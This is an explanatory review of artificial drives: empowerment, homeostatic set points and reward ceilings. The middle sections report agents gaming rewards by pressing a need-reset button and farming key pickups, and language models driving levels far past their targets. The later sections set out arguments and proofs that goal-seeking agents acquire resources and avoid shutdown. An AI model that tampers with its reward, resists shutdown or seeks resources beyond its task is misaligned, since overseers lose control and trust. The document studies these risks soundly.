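Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, tested an agent whose sensor limited its empowerment to 4 bits. The sensor gave the agent's rough bearing to a signal at the centre of a grid as one of 16 readings. An evolutionary algorithm searched for the set of up to ten moves that gave the most empowerment over four steps. Near the signal, four different moves were enough to reach the 4-bit limit. Farther out, where the agent had to travel a long way to change its bearing, the best sets reached only 2.81 bits. When the experimenters allowed longer jumps, four moves gave the full 4 bits at all six starting points they tried, so any further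 ability to move could not have increased the agent's empowerment.

Below the ceiling, returns diminish. Doubling the number of reachable outcomes adds one bit, since $\log_2 2N = 1 + \log_2 N$. An agent with eight options needs eight more to gain a bit, while an agent with a million needs another million. This looks a little like the falling value of successive meals, but it depends on how many options the agent has rather than how much it has recently consumed. Another hundred options are worth less to an agent that has many than to one that has few, and waiting does not change this. The value of additional options never becomes negative.

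### Raising the ceiling

Lengthening the agent's horizon from ten steps to 20 raises the number of cells it can reach in the endless grid to 841 and its empowerment to 9.72 bits. In the room of 121 cells, empowerment can't rise above 6.92 bits. At 20 steps the agent can reach every cell from every other, so empowerment is the same in the corner as in the centre, and the agent has no reason to leave the corner. Ji, Levine and colleagues found that the horizon also changes which spot is most attractive. In two rooms joined by a narrow door, an agent with a short horizon valued the middle of each room as well as the doorway, while one with a longer horizon valued the doorway most because it gives quick access to both rooms.

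More actuators increase empowerment if they lead to new outcomes. If the agent can also move diagonally, in ten steps it can reach 441 cells of the endless grid instead of 221, which adds almost exactly one bit.

Better sensors increase an agent's empowerment when they show it more of the effects of its actions. An agent in the endless grid that can see only which column it is in can distinguish 21 outcomes after ten steps instead of 221, so its empowerment is 4.39 bits. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) adds that knowing more about the starting position can increase empowerment but never reduce it. An agent that is lost in an endless grid can't predict what it will observe after a move, so it has no control over its observations even though it can still move.

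When actions and sensor readings are continuous, empowerment can grow without limit as sensors become more precise. Suppose an agent pushes a slider, and its pushes vary with a standard deviation of 1. If the random error in its reading of the slider's position also has a standard deviation of 1, its empowerment is 0.5 bits. Reducing the error to 0.1 raises empowerment to 3.33 bits, and reducing it to 0.001 raises it to 9.97 bits. Once the error is small, each further tenfold reduction adds about 3.3 bits. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that empowerment also becomes infinite if the agent can act with unlimited force, and suggests restricting the range of actions and adding noise.

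Those extra bits may be worthless. Ji, Levine and colleagues prove that an agent in a continuous world can have any number of distinguishable skills that all end very close together. Its empowerment is then enormous, but if nearby positions are about equally good, it can do almost nothing to improve its situation. They also prove that in finite worlds, empowerment guarantees a minimum ability to benefit from a task the agent learns about only later, if the task is equally likely to favour any state. Even so, a state with more empowerment isn't always more useful than one with less.

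Tools can also raise empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues put a box in the endless grid. When the agent could both push and see the box, its five-step empowerment near the box rose from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79, which equals its ten-step empowerment in the empty grid. When the agent could push the box but not see it, the box added no empowerment. An immovable box slightly lowered empowerment in the cells around it because it blocked the agent's movement.

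In another experiment by Ji, Levine and colleagues, a simulated agent started at the bottom of a corridor with a key at the top, and it needed the key to enter part of the room beyond. The agent fetched the key first and then settled in the middle of the room. It collected the key because the key gave it access to more places, and then it stopped because nothing else in that small world would have given it more options. A larger world with more keys could have kept it collecting for much longer.

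### What an agent can do and what it has learned it can do

The definition of empowerment fixes its true value for each state, but an agent that has to estimate its own empowerment changes its estimate as it learns. Similarly, a piano offers the same possibilities after ten years as when it arrived, but its owner's idea of them changes a great deal.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates empowerment by, roughly speaking, counting skills. The agent starts in some state and carries out a skill chosen at random. A neural network then tries to identify the skill from the agent's starting and ending states. The more reliably it does this, the larger the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can produce from that starting state. In theory, the estimate can't exceed the true empowerment, because the agent may have skills it hasn't discovered yet. This guarantee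 doesn't strictly hold in practice because real neural networks are imperfect.

The empowerment estimate rose steadily as the agents trained. This is the reverse of habituation, because an agent becomes more attracted to a place as it learns to do more there. The attraction stays at its highest level once the agent has learned everything it can do there.

An agent can also underestimate the empowerment a place offers. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) describes situations in which an agent can reach a large part of the world only by starting with a few very specific moves, such as those that cross a bridge. An agent that tries action sequences at random could easily miss the bridge. Once it found the way across, its estimate would jump although the world had not changed.

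Overestimates are a bigger problem. Ji, Lin and colleagues found that, without added noise, the network could assign arbitrarily high empowerment to skills that barely moved anything. One variant of their method, tested on a simulated four-legged robot, learned to identify skills from tiny movements, so it gave the robot a high score for hardly moving. A rising estimate is therefore weak evidence that an agent is gaining control. The researchers also measured what their agents did.

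### Houses, balls and blocks

The largest of these experiments used a version of *Crafter*, a survival game with 22 achievements in which the player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights zombies. In each game, one policy spent the first 100 steps trying to reach a state of high empowerment, and a second policy then performed a random skill for up to 900 more steps. The agent received no reward from the game. Ji, Lin and colleagues measured its empowerment only over its inventory, because an agent that sought control over its health might learn to injure itself.

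From about a billion training steps onwards, the agents unlocked seven or eight achievements per game, averaged over five training runs that were each tested in 128 random worlds. The best earlier method based on intrinsic rewards unlocked about 5.5. Agents collected wood and saplings, made a crafting table and used it to make tools. Early in training they surrounded themselves with plants and tables when enemies appeared at night, which the researchers call building a house. They also learned to dodge and kill zombies. Klyubin and colleagues had predicted that empowerment would favour survival, since a dead agent's actions all have the same effect and its empowerment is therefore zero. Agents rewarded only for staying alive also survived, but did not learn the more complicated crafting.

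Achievements are only a rough measure of empowerment. One variant unlocked more than nine of them, although its reward no longer estimated empowerment properly by the end of training. The evidence for house-building also comes from selected examples rather than a count of how often it happened.

In the simulated robot tasks, the agent's goal depended on which measurements the designers included in the empowerment estimate. When they included all 42 measurements of the four-legged robot and its surroundings, the robot walked to the middle of its arena and stayed there. When they included only the position of a ball, the robot went to the ball and learned to kick it in different directions. In another task, a robot gripper moved behind some blocks and waited. Agents trained by two older methods barely moved in the first task, and in the block task they knocked the blocks about but did not stay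 near them.

Ji, Lin and colleagues describe the first policy as gathering empowerment and the second as spending it, because a robot that has run to one wall has fewer places within easy reach than it had in the middle. Spending differs from eating because it leaves the robot with more to gain from returning to the middle. The experimenters, rather than the robot, decided when to start spending. They switched policies after 100 steps in every task, so the results show that agents gather materials and hold good positions for that long, but not whether an agent in *Crafter* would ever gather enough wood to stop seeking more.

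### Two pendulums and a flock

Other agents change how much control an agent has. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) simulated two pendulums joined at their tips by an elastic cord. Each agent could turn only its own pendulum's hinge, and its empowerment measured only its control over that pendulum's angle. An agent has the most control when its pendulum is balanced upright, because a small push can then send it either way.

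When one agent was much stronger, it usually swung upright and stayed there, and the cord held the weaker one back. When the two had similar strength, both could rise together, but each generally had less empowerment than a strong agent dominating a weak one. Below a certain strength, neither swung upright. Nobody had rewarded the agents for dominance. Each treated the other's movements as noise in its own channel, and the stronger agent's best position happened to restrict the weaker one.

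When Shah and colleagues instead gave one agent the task of increasing the other's empowerment, the helped agent could stand upright even when it was too weak to do so alone. So the harm in the first version came from whose empowerment counted, as well as from the difference in strength.

In a simulated flock of 125 agents, the usual rule of copying neighbours brought every agent onto the same heading and steadily reduced their average empowerment. Agents that sought their own empowerment split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and each agent kept more control over its heading. They resisted alignment throughout the simulation, as would be expected if keeping control does not weaken the drive to seek it.

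### An agent and its dial

Belikov worries that an agent might settle on one easily controlled object, such as a switch with many settings, and compares this to people who get hooked on computer games. The worry is plausible because an agent beside a dial that it can turn to any of 1,024 settings in one move has about 10 bits of one-step empowerment, compared with 2.32 bits on the open grid. An agent can also get 10 bits from another agent that replies predictably to whichever of 1,024 messages it receives, and the two can exchange meaningless messages forever.

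An agent that stays at its dial still values the dial as much as it ever did, and would prefer a bigger one. It looks satisfied because it has stopped searching, but a sated animal also values food less than it did when it was hungry.

The agent may not go to the bigger dial, though. Suppose a dial with 2,048 settings, worth 11 bits a step, stands 20 steps away across open floor. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying is worth 1,000 bits and going is worth about 942, so the agent stays. With a discount factor of 0.999, staying is worth 10,000 bits and going about 10,828, so it leaves. An agent that looks only one step ahead would stay in either case, because its first step would take it somewhere worse. An agent that stays can therefore seem content when it is only short-sighted. An experimenter could test for this by placing the larger dial within reach, because this agent would switch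 to it, whereas a sated animal would leave a second helping alone.

Whether the behaviour resembles compulsion depends on which reward the designer uses. An agent rewarded for what it *could* do only has to stand beside the dial, which is more like hoarding money than compulsive gambling. Belikov mostly discusses a practical substitute that rewards the information the agent's actions actually carry. To maximise that reward, the agent must keep turning the dial to random settings, which is much more like the mice that kept pressing a lever for brain stimulation without slowing down.

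Even then, "compulsion" usually means that someone carries on despite wanting to stop, or at the expense of other things they care about. An agent with no other reward has nothing to neglect. If a designer added a task that gave more reward than the dial, a well-trained agent would switch to it, whereas a compulsive gambler would often keep gambling. Settling at the dial is therefore a stable preference for the best position the agent knows how to reach, rather than satisfaction or compulsion, and it lasts as long as the position does.

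Belikov doubts that changing the agent alone can solve the problem, and looks for a solution in the environment. Other agents might disturb the dial or compete for it, but they might also agree to keep one each. Limited energy is a more dependable way to interrupt the agent's time at the dial. If every action uses energy and the agent's movements become unreliable as it runs low, its empowerment falls and it has a reason to recharge. Belikov proposes this as an experiment but reports no results. The limit would not make the dial less appealing, so the agent would return to it as soon as it had recharged.

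## Does a set point keep an artificial drive in check?

An agent that seeks empowerment never has enough of it. A designer who wants the agent to stop could give it a set point. Pihlakas (2024) argues in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* that goals with set points would make machines safer and closer to what people need.

### Too much and too little

Much of the worry about powerful AI concerns a machine that maximises one quantity without limit, such as the number of paperclips it makes. Animals don't treat food or water this way. Drinking far too much harms an animal's own water balance, even if nothing else suffers. Pihlakas thinks a set point also weakens the incentive for extreme measures, because an agent near its target has little left to gain from them. The agent may still seek resources to make sure it achieves a limited goal.

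Pihlakas also wants agents to have several needs, because food does not make up for a lack of water. Squaring each shortfall before adding them up gives an agent a reason to balance its needs. Being four units short of food with enough water gives a total of 16, while being two units short of each gives only 8, although the combined shortage is the same. The agent therefore gains most by attending to whichever need is furthest from its target.

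Money and other means to an end have no set point or natural limit, so Pihlakas proposes diminishing returns for them, with each further gain counting for less. The agent should also treat its needs somewhat like constraints, which it can bend slightly but not trade away for any amount of money.

A set point is stricter than *satisficing*, which means looking for something good enough instead of the best. The American social scientist Herbert Simon applied this idea to human decisions in 1956. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies it to language models, with a method that makes an answer as helpful as possible while keeping its harmlessness score above a threshold. In one test, harmlessness scores ran from −36 to 0. The language model GPT-4 judged over 90 per cent of answers scoring −12 or more to be harmless, so there was little point in pushing the score much higher.

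Suppose three agents collect some good, and 100 units are enough.

| Units collected | Value to a maximiser | Value to a satisficer | Value with a set point of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | −2,500 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 200 | 200 | 1 | −10,000 |

The satisficer has no reason to go from 100 to 200 and no reason to avoid it, so even a slight side benefit could tip it towards 200. The agent with the set point would need a strong reason to go there. In the language-model method, the threshold rules out some answers, but the program never stops maximising helpfulness.

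### The ceiling on relief

A homeostatic reward also limits an agent's total reward. Keramati and Gutkin's model rewards each reduction in drive and penalizes each increase, so the rewards over $T$ steps add up to $D_0 - D_T$ because the intermediate drives cancel. A drive can't fall below zero, so the total can't exceed $D_0$, the drive at the start. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, proves that the same limit holds with discounting. The animal that began four units short, with a drive of 16, can't receive more than 16 in total, however many meals it eats. If it begins at its set point, the limit is zero and it can only avoid losses.

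The total reward is therefore capped over one uninterrupted life. But many experiments repeatedly restart the agent with its needs partly unmet. The cap then applies separately to each episode, so an agent that can earn at most 0.75 per episode can earn up to 750 over a thousand episodes.

The ceiling also depends on penalizing the agent when its needs grow back. Suppose a meal reduces the animal's deficit from four units to three, and the deficit then grows back to four. The meal brings a reward of 7 and the returning hunger brings a penalty of 7. If a designer rewards the relief but doesn't penalize the hunger, the ceiling disappears.

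| Rounds of eating and getting hungry | Total if hunger costs reward | Total if only relief earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 10 | 0 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 7,000 |

Without the charge, the animal would do best by getting hungry as often as possible.

### Learning to stay fed

The ceiling limits the reward an agent can earn, but the agent still has to learn to keep its needs near their set points. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to balance two nutrients, red and blue. The robot controlled eight joints and could sense coloured food balls around it. Each ball added 0.1 to the matching nutrient, and both nutrients drained slowly. The robot died if either nutrient went more than 1 above or below its set point. Starting from the set point, it would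 starve in about five and a half simulated minutes without food, and about ten surplus balls of one colour would also kill it.

The robot received reward for reducing its squared distance from the set point, minus small penalties for effort and bad posture. It received no reward for walking or finding food.

Yoshida and colleagues compared the robots with animals whose only food has the wrong mix of nutrients. Suppose an animal needs 10 units each of protein and carbohydrate, but its food contains twice as much protein as carbohydrate. It can't meet both targets exactly, and biologists have described three ways of compromising.

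| Rule | Protein eaten | Carbohydrate eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Get as close as possible to the double target | 12 | 6 |
| Make the surplus equal to the shortfall | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Meet the carbohydrate target and ignore protein | 20 | 10 |

The robots reproduced all three patterns with the same reward and learning settings, and which pattern appeared depended on how their simulated bodies used food. For instance, when a surplus of one nutrient automatically made up for a shortage of the other, the robots made the surplus and shortfall equal. Yoshida and colleagues designed each metabolism to suit a particular pattern, so the match is weak evidence about how animals arrive at these compromises. It is better evidence that a program can balance two needs while learning to control a complicated body.

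Other learners have failed at much simpler tasks. Pihlakas tested three standard learning algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, in a world of 25 squares with food on some of them. When agents earned points only for eating, DQN scored about 19.9, the same as a set of hand-written rules. When agents also lost points for being too hungry or too full, the rules scored 8.2, while DQN scored about −91, no better than an agent moving at random. Neither PPO nor A2C did better than DQN. The language model GPT-4o mini did almost perfectly on the first task and scored −92.75 on the second, though it had only one trial.

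The hand-written rules show that the second task was possible. The scores are evidence that learners can fail to keep to a set point, but not that they tend to overshoot it, because the scores don't distinguish eating too much from eating too little. The robots used PPO too. They may have succeeded partly because they earned reward for every small move towards the set point, while Pihlakas's agents lost points only once they had left the safe range. The experiments also differed in many other ways.

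### A button that resets the needs

Metoyer used PPO in two small grid worlds to test whether the ceiling protects a reward from exploitation. In DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. A solution earns between 0.1 and 1 point, and faster solutions earn more.

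The agents also had three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each started at 0.5 and grew slightly at every step. Seeing a new view, picking something up or changing a door relieved the corresponding need. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$. No agent could earn more than 0.75 in reward from its needs in one episode.

Some agents could also press what was in effect a button that set all three needs to zero. This is a form of *wireheading*, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal instead of doing what the designer meant to reward. The rats that stimulated their own brains did something similar, but the current didn't reduce their bodies' need for food. The button removes the needs themselves, so the ceiling of 0.75 still applies.

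| Agents | DoorKey: runs solved | KeyCorridor: runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| With needs, no button | 71 of 80 | 20 of 20 |
| With needs and a free button | 2 of 80 | 0 of 20 |

The needs helped until agents could press a button to reset them. In one DoorKey setting, agents solved the task in 11 of 20 runs with the task reward alone, in all 20 with needs, and in 1 with needs and the button. DoorKey agents with the button still picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six.

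### Why the agents failed

The agents may not have preferred the button to the task, since that would have been a poor choice. An agent that never solves the task earns at most 0.75. In DoorKey, an agent could instead press the button once and then solve the task in 17 steps, a typical length for the shortest solution. Before discounting, it would earn almost 0.75 from its needs and about 0.97 from the task.

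Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each world and found a solution worth more than 0.75 for every one, at every rate of growth used in training. With the button, the best solutions Metoyer found involved pressing it once or twice and earned at least 1.46 after discounting. The trained DoorKey agents earned about 0.7.

Metoyer did this check after the experiments, and it assumes knowledge of the whole layout, whereas the agents saw only part of it. This is a small problem, because in the main comparison agents without the button learned to solve DoorKey from the same partial view, often in about 20 steps, and an agent with the button can always leave it alone.

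The agents' choices stayed close to random. They did not come to press the button constantly either, and they learned almost nothing except to adjust their pressing a little. Metoyer measured randomness with entropy, which would be 1.95 (in natural units) for an agent that chose equally among its seven actions. The DoorKey agents with the button had median entropies between 1.84 and 1.94. An agent choosing at random would press the button on 14 per cent of steps. These agents pressed it on 6 to 10 per cent of steps when needs grew slowly, and on 19 to 27 per cent when needs grew four times as fast.

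With the button, an agent that acts at random would earn roughly 0.69 of the possible 0.75 when its needs grow by 1/160 per step, because it presses the button every seventh step on average. Better behaviour can therefore hardly increase its reward from the needs. The button also removes a useful hint. Without the button, picking up the key for the first time relieves a need of about 0.5 and earns about 0.25. A few steps after a button press, the same action earns almost nothing. But losing the hint can't be the whole explanation, because agents without any needs still solved 11 of 20 runs.

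Metoyer suggests a further reason. Pressing the button brings relief immediately and often, while an agent that acts almost at random seldom reaches the goal. PPO usually rescales its learning signals within each small batch of experience, so the frequent relief may drown out the rare success. Metoyer did not test this explanation, but it fits the training records. Of the 80 DoorKey runs with the button, 79 reached the goal at least once, half of them within about 27,000 of the 2 million training steps. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task first, so most of these agents had not abandoned a task they had mastered.

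Penalizing button presses solved the problem when the penalty was large enough. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, agents solved DoorKey in 3 of 20 runs. With a penalty of 0.1, they solved it in all 20, though they learned more slowly than agents without a button. The same rough calculation may explain the difference. With discounting, a random agent's presses count as about 14, so the total penalty is about 0.14 at the lower setting and 1.4 at the higher one. The higher total cancels out everything the agent could gain from its needs. Designers can use this remedy only if they know that the button exists.

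### Dropping the key and picking it up again

An agent can also exploit a reward when there is no button to press. In DoorKey, it can repeatedly drop the key and pick it up again to relieve its need to grasp, which Metoyer calls farming. When agents received a fixed bonus for each pickup and no penalty as the need grew back, they farmed the bonus in all 20 runs. They picked up the key about 297 times per episode and earned 77 points from the bonus, a hundred times the maximum possible under the homeostatic reward.

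Agents with needs and no button sometimes farmed too, even though penalizing the return of a need had removed the net reward for farming. None did so when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. While they kept relieving the need to grasp, the other two needs rose almost to their maximum. In the runs with the fastest growth, farmers ended with a reward of about −1.3 to −1.5 from their needs.

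Metoyer wrote down 23 hypotheses before training, and 9 failed. One was a formula for how tempting farming would be. Another was that agents farm because they get into the habit before they find the goal. But when agents started near the goal early in training, 10 of 20 farmed, compared with 9 of 20 otherwise. Metoyer also wrongly predicted that farming would persist in KeyCorridor, where it died out, and that a penalty of 0.1 would leave most agents pressing the button and failing the task.

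These failures make the explanations less certain than the results. Farming in DoorKey also disappeared when Metoyer switched off PPO's rescaling, so it depends on details of the learning method as well as the reward. All the experiments used the same algorithm with nearly the same settings, and a different learner might cope better with the button.

### An appetite for novelty

A count-based bonus has no general need for novelty that is satisfied and later returns. Metoyer gave agents a need to explore that works this way, and no other needs, then compared it with an episodic novelty bonus.

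| Reward for exploring | Small grid: runs solved | Larger grid: runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic novelty | 17 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Need that grows by 1/640 per step | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Need that grows by 1/160 per step | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The difference between 8 and 6 could easily be chance, but the agents with episodic novelty also had better average success throughout training on both grids.

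Satiation may be part of the problem. A new view lowers the need by 0.1. When the need is at 0.5, this reduces its square by 0.09, but at 0.1 the reduction is only 0.01. An agent that has just seen several new views therefore has little reason to look further, even if it hasn't found the goal. Satiation doesn't explain why the faster-growing need did worse, since faster growth should have restored the agent's interest sooner.

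Metoyer had also expected agents with all three needs to hurry as those needs grew. But these agents first solved DoorKey after about 312,000 training steps when their needs grew by 1/160 per step, and after about 283,000 when their needs never grew back. The earlier advantage of the three needs came mainly from the rewards for picking up the key and opening the door.

### Language models and target levels

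Researchers can give a language model a set point as a written instruction. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in a game of 100 steps. At each step, the model chose how much to consume, and a random change then moved its level by between −5 and +3. The level fell by 1 per step on average, so the model had to keep consuming to maintain it. The model earned 1 point for each unit consumed. If the level was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points per step for every unit of the difference. A model 20 units over would lose 200 points per step until the level came down, so consuming that much would lower its total score.

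*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that two language models largely succeeded when they had one level to maintain. With two independent levels, they often behaved well for tens of steps and then drove one far past its target. One model consumed more at each step than at the last. Sometimes a model stopped correcting the other level. The models usually did not recover once this began.

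The game's history still fit in the models' context, and the models could see the rules and a separate score for each level. Pihlakas and colleagues suggest that the models may fall back on maximising, or may continue the pattern of their own earlier answers. If they are continuing a pattern, their behaviour would look like a limitless appetite but have no drive behind it. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by showing the model only the rules and the current levels, which are enough to play well. If the runaway consumption stopped, the better explanation would be that the models had been copying their earlier answers. The study ran only ten trials per model, and researchers identified the patterns by reading the logs, so it can show that such failures happen but not how common they are.

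Language models can hold one level for more than 100 steps. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (Østensen, Mino Calero et al., 2026) tested five models on controlling the temperature of a small box with a heater and a fan. The target changed over time, and each model made one decision per minute for about 360 minutes. Qwen-3 14B missed the target by 0.086 °C on average. Mistral 7B and GPT-4o stayed within 1 °C on average, while the two smallest models kept the fan on and left the box several degrees too cold.

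When the models were also told to use the heater as little as possible, Qwen-3's average error rose only to 0.098 °C, but Mistral's rose to 6.5 °C because it almost stopped heating. The instructions ranked minimal heater use above an accurate temperature, so a model that followed them literally would leave the heater off and let the box get cold. Mistral's error is therefore poor evidence that it could not hold a set point, although Østensen and colleagues count it as a failure to balance the two aims.

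## Which artificial drives could grow without bound?

A set point caps an animal's total reward only because the animal loses reward when it gets hungry again. The caps on other artificial rewards also depend on conditions. The table applies the four tests to seven rewards. Its last column lists changes that would lift a cap or, where there is no cap, make the total reward grow faster.

| Reward | Falls with consumption? | Returns after deprivation? | Capped per step? | Capped in total? | What would lift the cap |
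|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostatic reward | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the current drive | Yes, at the starting drive | Rewarding relief without charging for hunger; restarting the agent |
| Pay-once novelty | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, in a finite world | New states; a reset of the record |
| Count-based bonus | Yes | No | Yes | No | Resets and forgetting speed up the total |
| Prediction error | Only if the agent can learn | Only if it forgets or the world changes | Yes, if errors have a largest size | Only if errors vanish fast enough | Noise |
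| Learning progress | Yes | Only if it forgets or the world changes | Yes, at the current error | Yes, at the starting error | New tasks; a logarithmic scale; ignoring setbacks |
| Information gain | Yes | Only if the world changes | Yes, on average | Yes, on average, with finite possibilities | Endless possibilities; a changing world |
| Empowerment | No | Nothing to restore | Yes, with finite actions and observations | No | Longer horizons, better sensors and tools raise the cap per step |

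Of the drives compared here, only homeostatic reward reliably returns after deprivation and still has a capped total. The total reward from a renewable curiosity drive would have no limit unless the agent also lost reward when deprived of novelty.

The limit on reward from first-visit novelty bonuses, learning progress and information gain depends on how much there is to find or learn. An agent that gets a bonus only on its first visit to each state can earn nothing more once it has visited all 100 states of its world. A door to 50 new states would let it earn another 50 bonuses, so it has a reason to look for doors. By contrast, a second larder doesn't raise the maximum reward an animal can get from food, although it may save the animal from going hungry. An agent rewarded for empowerment also has a reason to raise its own limit, which it may be able to do by getting better sensors and tools.

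### Reward, motivation and resources

An agent's total reward, the strength of its motivation and the resources it pursues can each grow while the others don't. Strength of motivation here means how much the agent would give up at a given moment to get what it wants.

| Agent | Total reward | Strength of motivation | Resources pursued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment agent beside a dial with 1,024 settings | Grows by 10 bits a step | Constant | One dial |
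| Animal with no food | Falls | Grows | Enough food to fill its deficit |
| Agent that keeps checking finished work | Stays below a fixed limit | Shrinks | Grow without limit |

In the worked example of hunger, an animal fasts until its deficit rises from four units to five. This lowers its total reward by 9 points but raises the value of its next meal from 7 to 9, so the animal wants food more.

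Most worries about powerful AI concern the resources an agent would take, but the strength of its motivation also matters because it determines what the agent would sacrifice. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that an AI might want power, but not enough to wipe out humanity. They compare such an AI to a state that seeks power but doesn't destroy all its rivals, perhaps because it places some value on their people.

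### How a limited goal can favour endless resources

The agent that keeps checking its work comes from an argument about instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a chess-playing robot that would resist being switched off, because it couldn't play chess while off. It would also try to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because having more of these helps with almost any goal.

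In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) calls such tendencies drives and expects them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because nobody would say that people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, although most have good reasons to do it (*The Superintelligent Will*, 2012). Unlike hunger, an instrumental goal lasts as long as it remains useful.

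The chess robot can always play another game, so it always has a use for more resources. Bostrom extends the argument to goals that an agent can complete. Suppose an agent's only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Even after making them, it might have miscounted, or one might be faulty, so it can use spare resources to check its work and correct any mistakes.

Suppose the agent is 99 per cent certain of success and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check raises its chance of success by 0.009, the second by 0.0009 and the third by 0.00009. All possible checks together add no more than 0.01, but each one adds something, so the agent never has a reason to stop. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that such arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal. If anything that makes success more likely promotes the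 goal, then even the thousandth check promotes it slightly.

This resembles Hobbes's account of the desire for power, except that Bostrom's agent has no rivals and only its own doubt keeps it going.

### Costs, impatience and better things to do

Bostrom's example assumes that further checks have no relevant downside and that the agent has nothing better to do. If each check has a downside equivalent to 0.0001, the agent stops after two checks, because the third would gain it only 0.00009.

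Bostrom expects costs to keep falling for a very advanced agent. It could build one self-copying space probe, and the copies could gather resources from many star systems for little more than the cost of building the first. If the first check costs 0.001 and each later check costs a tenth as much as the one before, the agent never stops. The argument therefore requires costs to fall as fast as benefits. Such a fall is plausible for an agent with self-copying probes and no competitors, but less so for one that has to buy its electricity. Bostrom accepts that agents with less technology, or with equally powerful rivals, may not find expansion worthwhile.

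Gallow objects more generally in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an AI that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by gathering resources first. Once the milk has arrived, though, delay no longer matters, so Bostrom's argument applies again if the AI has any doubt about the delivery.

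Some people reply that a superintelligent agent would have much lower costs. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, and that this reply therefore assumes something about the agent's desires. This is fair against a claim about every possible agent, but the paperclip agent has only one desire, and it has no other use for its time once it has made its paperclips.

Impatience may not stop the agent either. To an impatient agent today, resources that arrive in a hundred million years count for almost nothing, but so do the resources needed to launch a probe at that time. Bostrom therefore concludes that the launch will be worthwhile then if a similar one is worthwhile now.

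This is right if the benefits come soon after the resources are spent. Suppose a shipment is worth 100 times the resources used to fetch it, and the agent uses a discount factor of 0.9 per year. The shipment is then worthwhile only if it arrives within 43 years. Bostrom also imagines an agent that cares only about its home planet and gathers resources from space to protect it. Resources from farther away take longer to arrive, so an impatient agent of this kind would eventually stop expanding, while an agent that can use resources wherever it finds them would not.

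A designer can more easily give the agent other things to do. An agent with several needs can usually gain more than 0.00009 by attending to another need, although extra resources might help it meet all its needs. The designer could also count anything above 99 per cent certainty as success. The agent would then gain nothing from further checking but, like any satisficer, would have no reason to avoid it.

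An agent can do great damage even when its goal has a best possible outcome. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent with a fixed goal that depends only on outcomes and only approximates what its designer wants. The paper assumes that the goal has a highest-ranked outcome, so the agent can't pursue ever more of something. It proves that, under certain further conditions, a sufficiently capable agent would still cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplied an impractical amount of information about what people value.

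In their example of software that manages an energy grid, a coding agent that acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone cause a disaster. The danger comes from competence, and they show that limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces useful results. The proof concerns an agent that knows its environment and always finds the best plan. Metoyer's agents were far less capable than that, and failed their tasks once they could reset their own needs.

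### What researchers have proved about power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of the claim that most goals favour keeping options open. An optimal policy is one that earns as much reward as possible. For example, an agent might have to choose between going left, which leaves it in state A forever, and going right, which lets it choose between staying in B and staying in C. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these states. Going right is best in four of them and going left in two.

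The general proof uses the same symmetry. Whenever the left path is better under a set of rewards, swapping the rewards of A and B makes the right path better. So the right path is better at least as often as the left, and here it is better more often because it offers an extra option.

An agent that has been switched off can't move to any other state. If it could instead settle in any of 1,000 other states, and each state had a different reward, being off would be best in only one in 1,001 of the possible ways to assign those rewards. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future tend to avoid being shut down.

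The tendency depends on how easily the agent is satisfied. Suppose two of the three states are worth 1 and the third is worth 0. If A is the bad state, the agent has to go right. If B or C is the bad state, it can get a reward of 1 either way, so it needs the extra option in only one case out of three. If only one state is worth 1, the agent has to go right in two cases out of three. An easily satisfied agent thus has less reason to seek options, but the symmetry never gives it a reason to avoid them.

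Turner and colleagues also define a measure of power, roughly the average of the best rewards an agent could obtain across many possible goals. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can reach and stay in any of $n$ states has an average best reward of $n/(n+1)$, which is 0.5 for one state, 0.9 for nine and 0.99 for 99. This average never exceeds 1, whereas empowerment grows by one bit every time the number of options doubles. An agent that wanted this kind of power for its own sake would soon have little left to gain.

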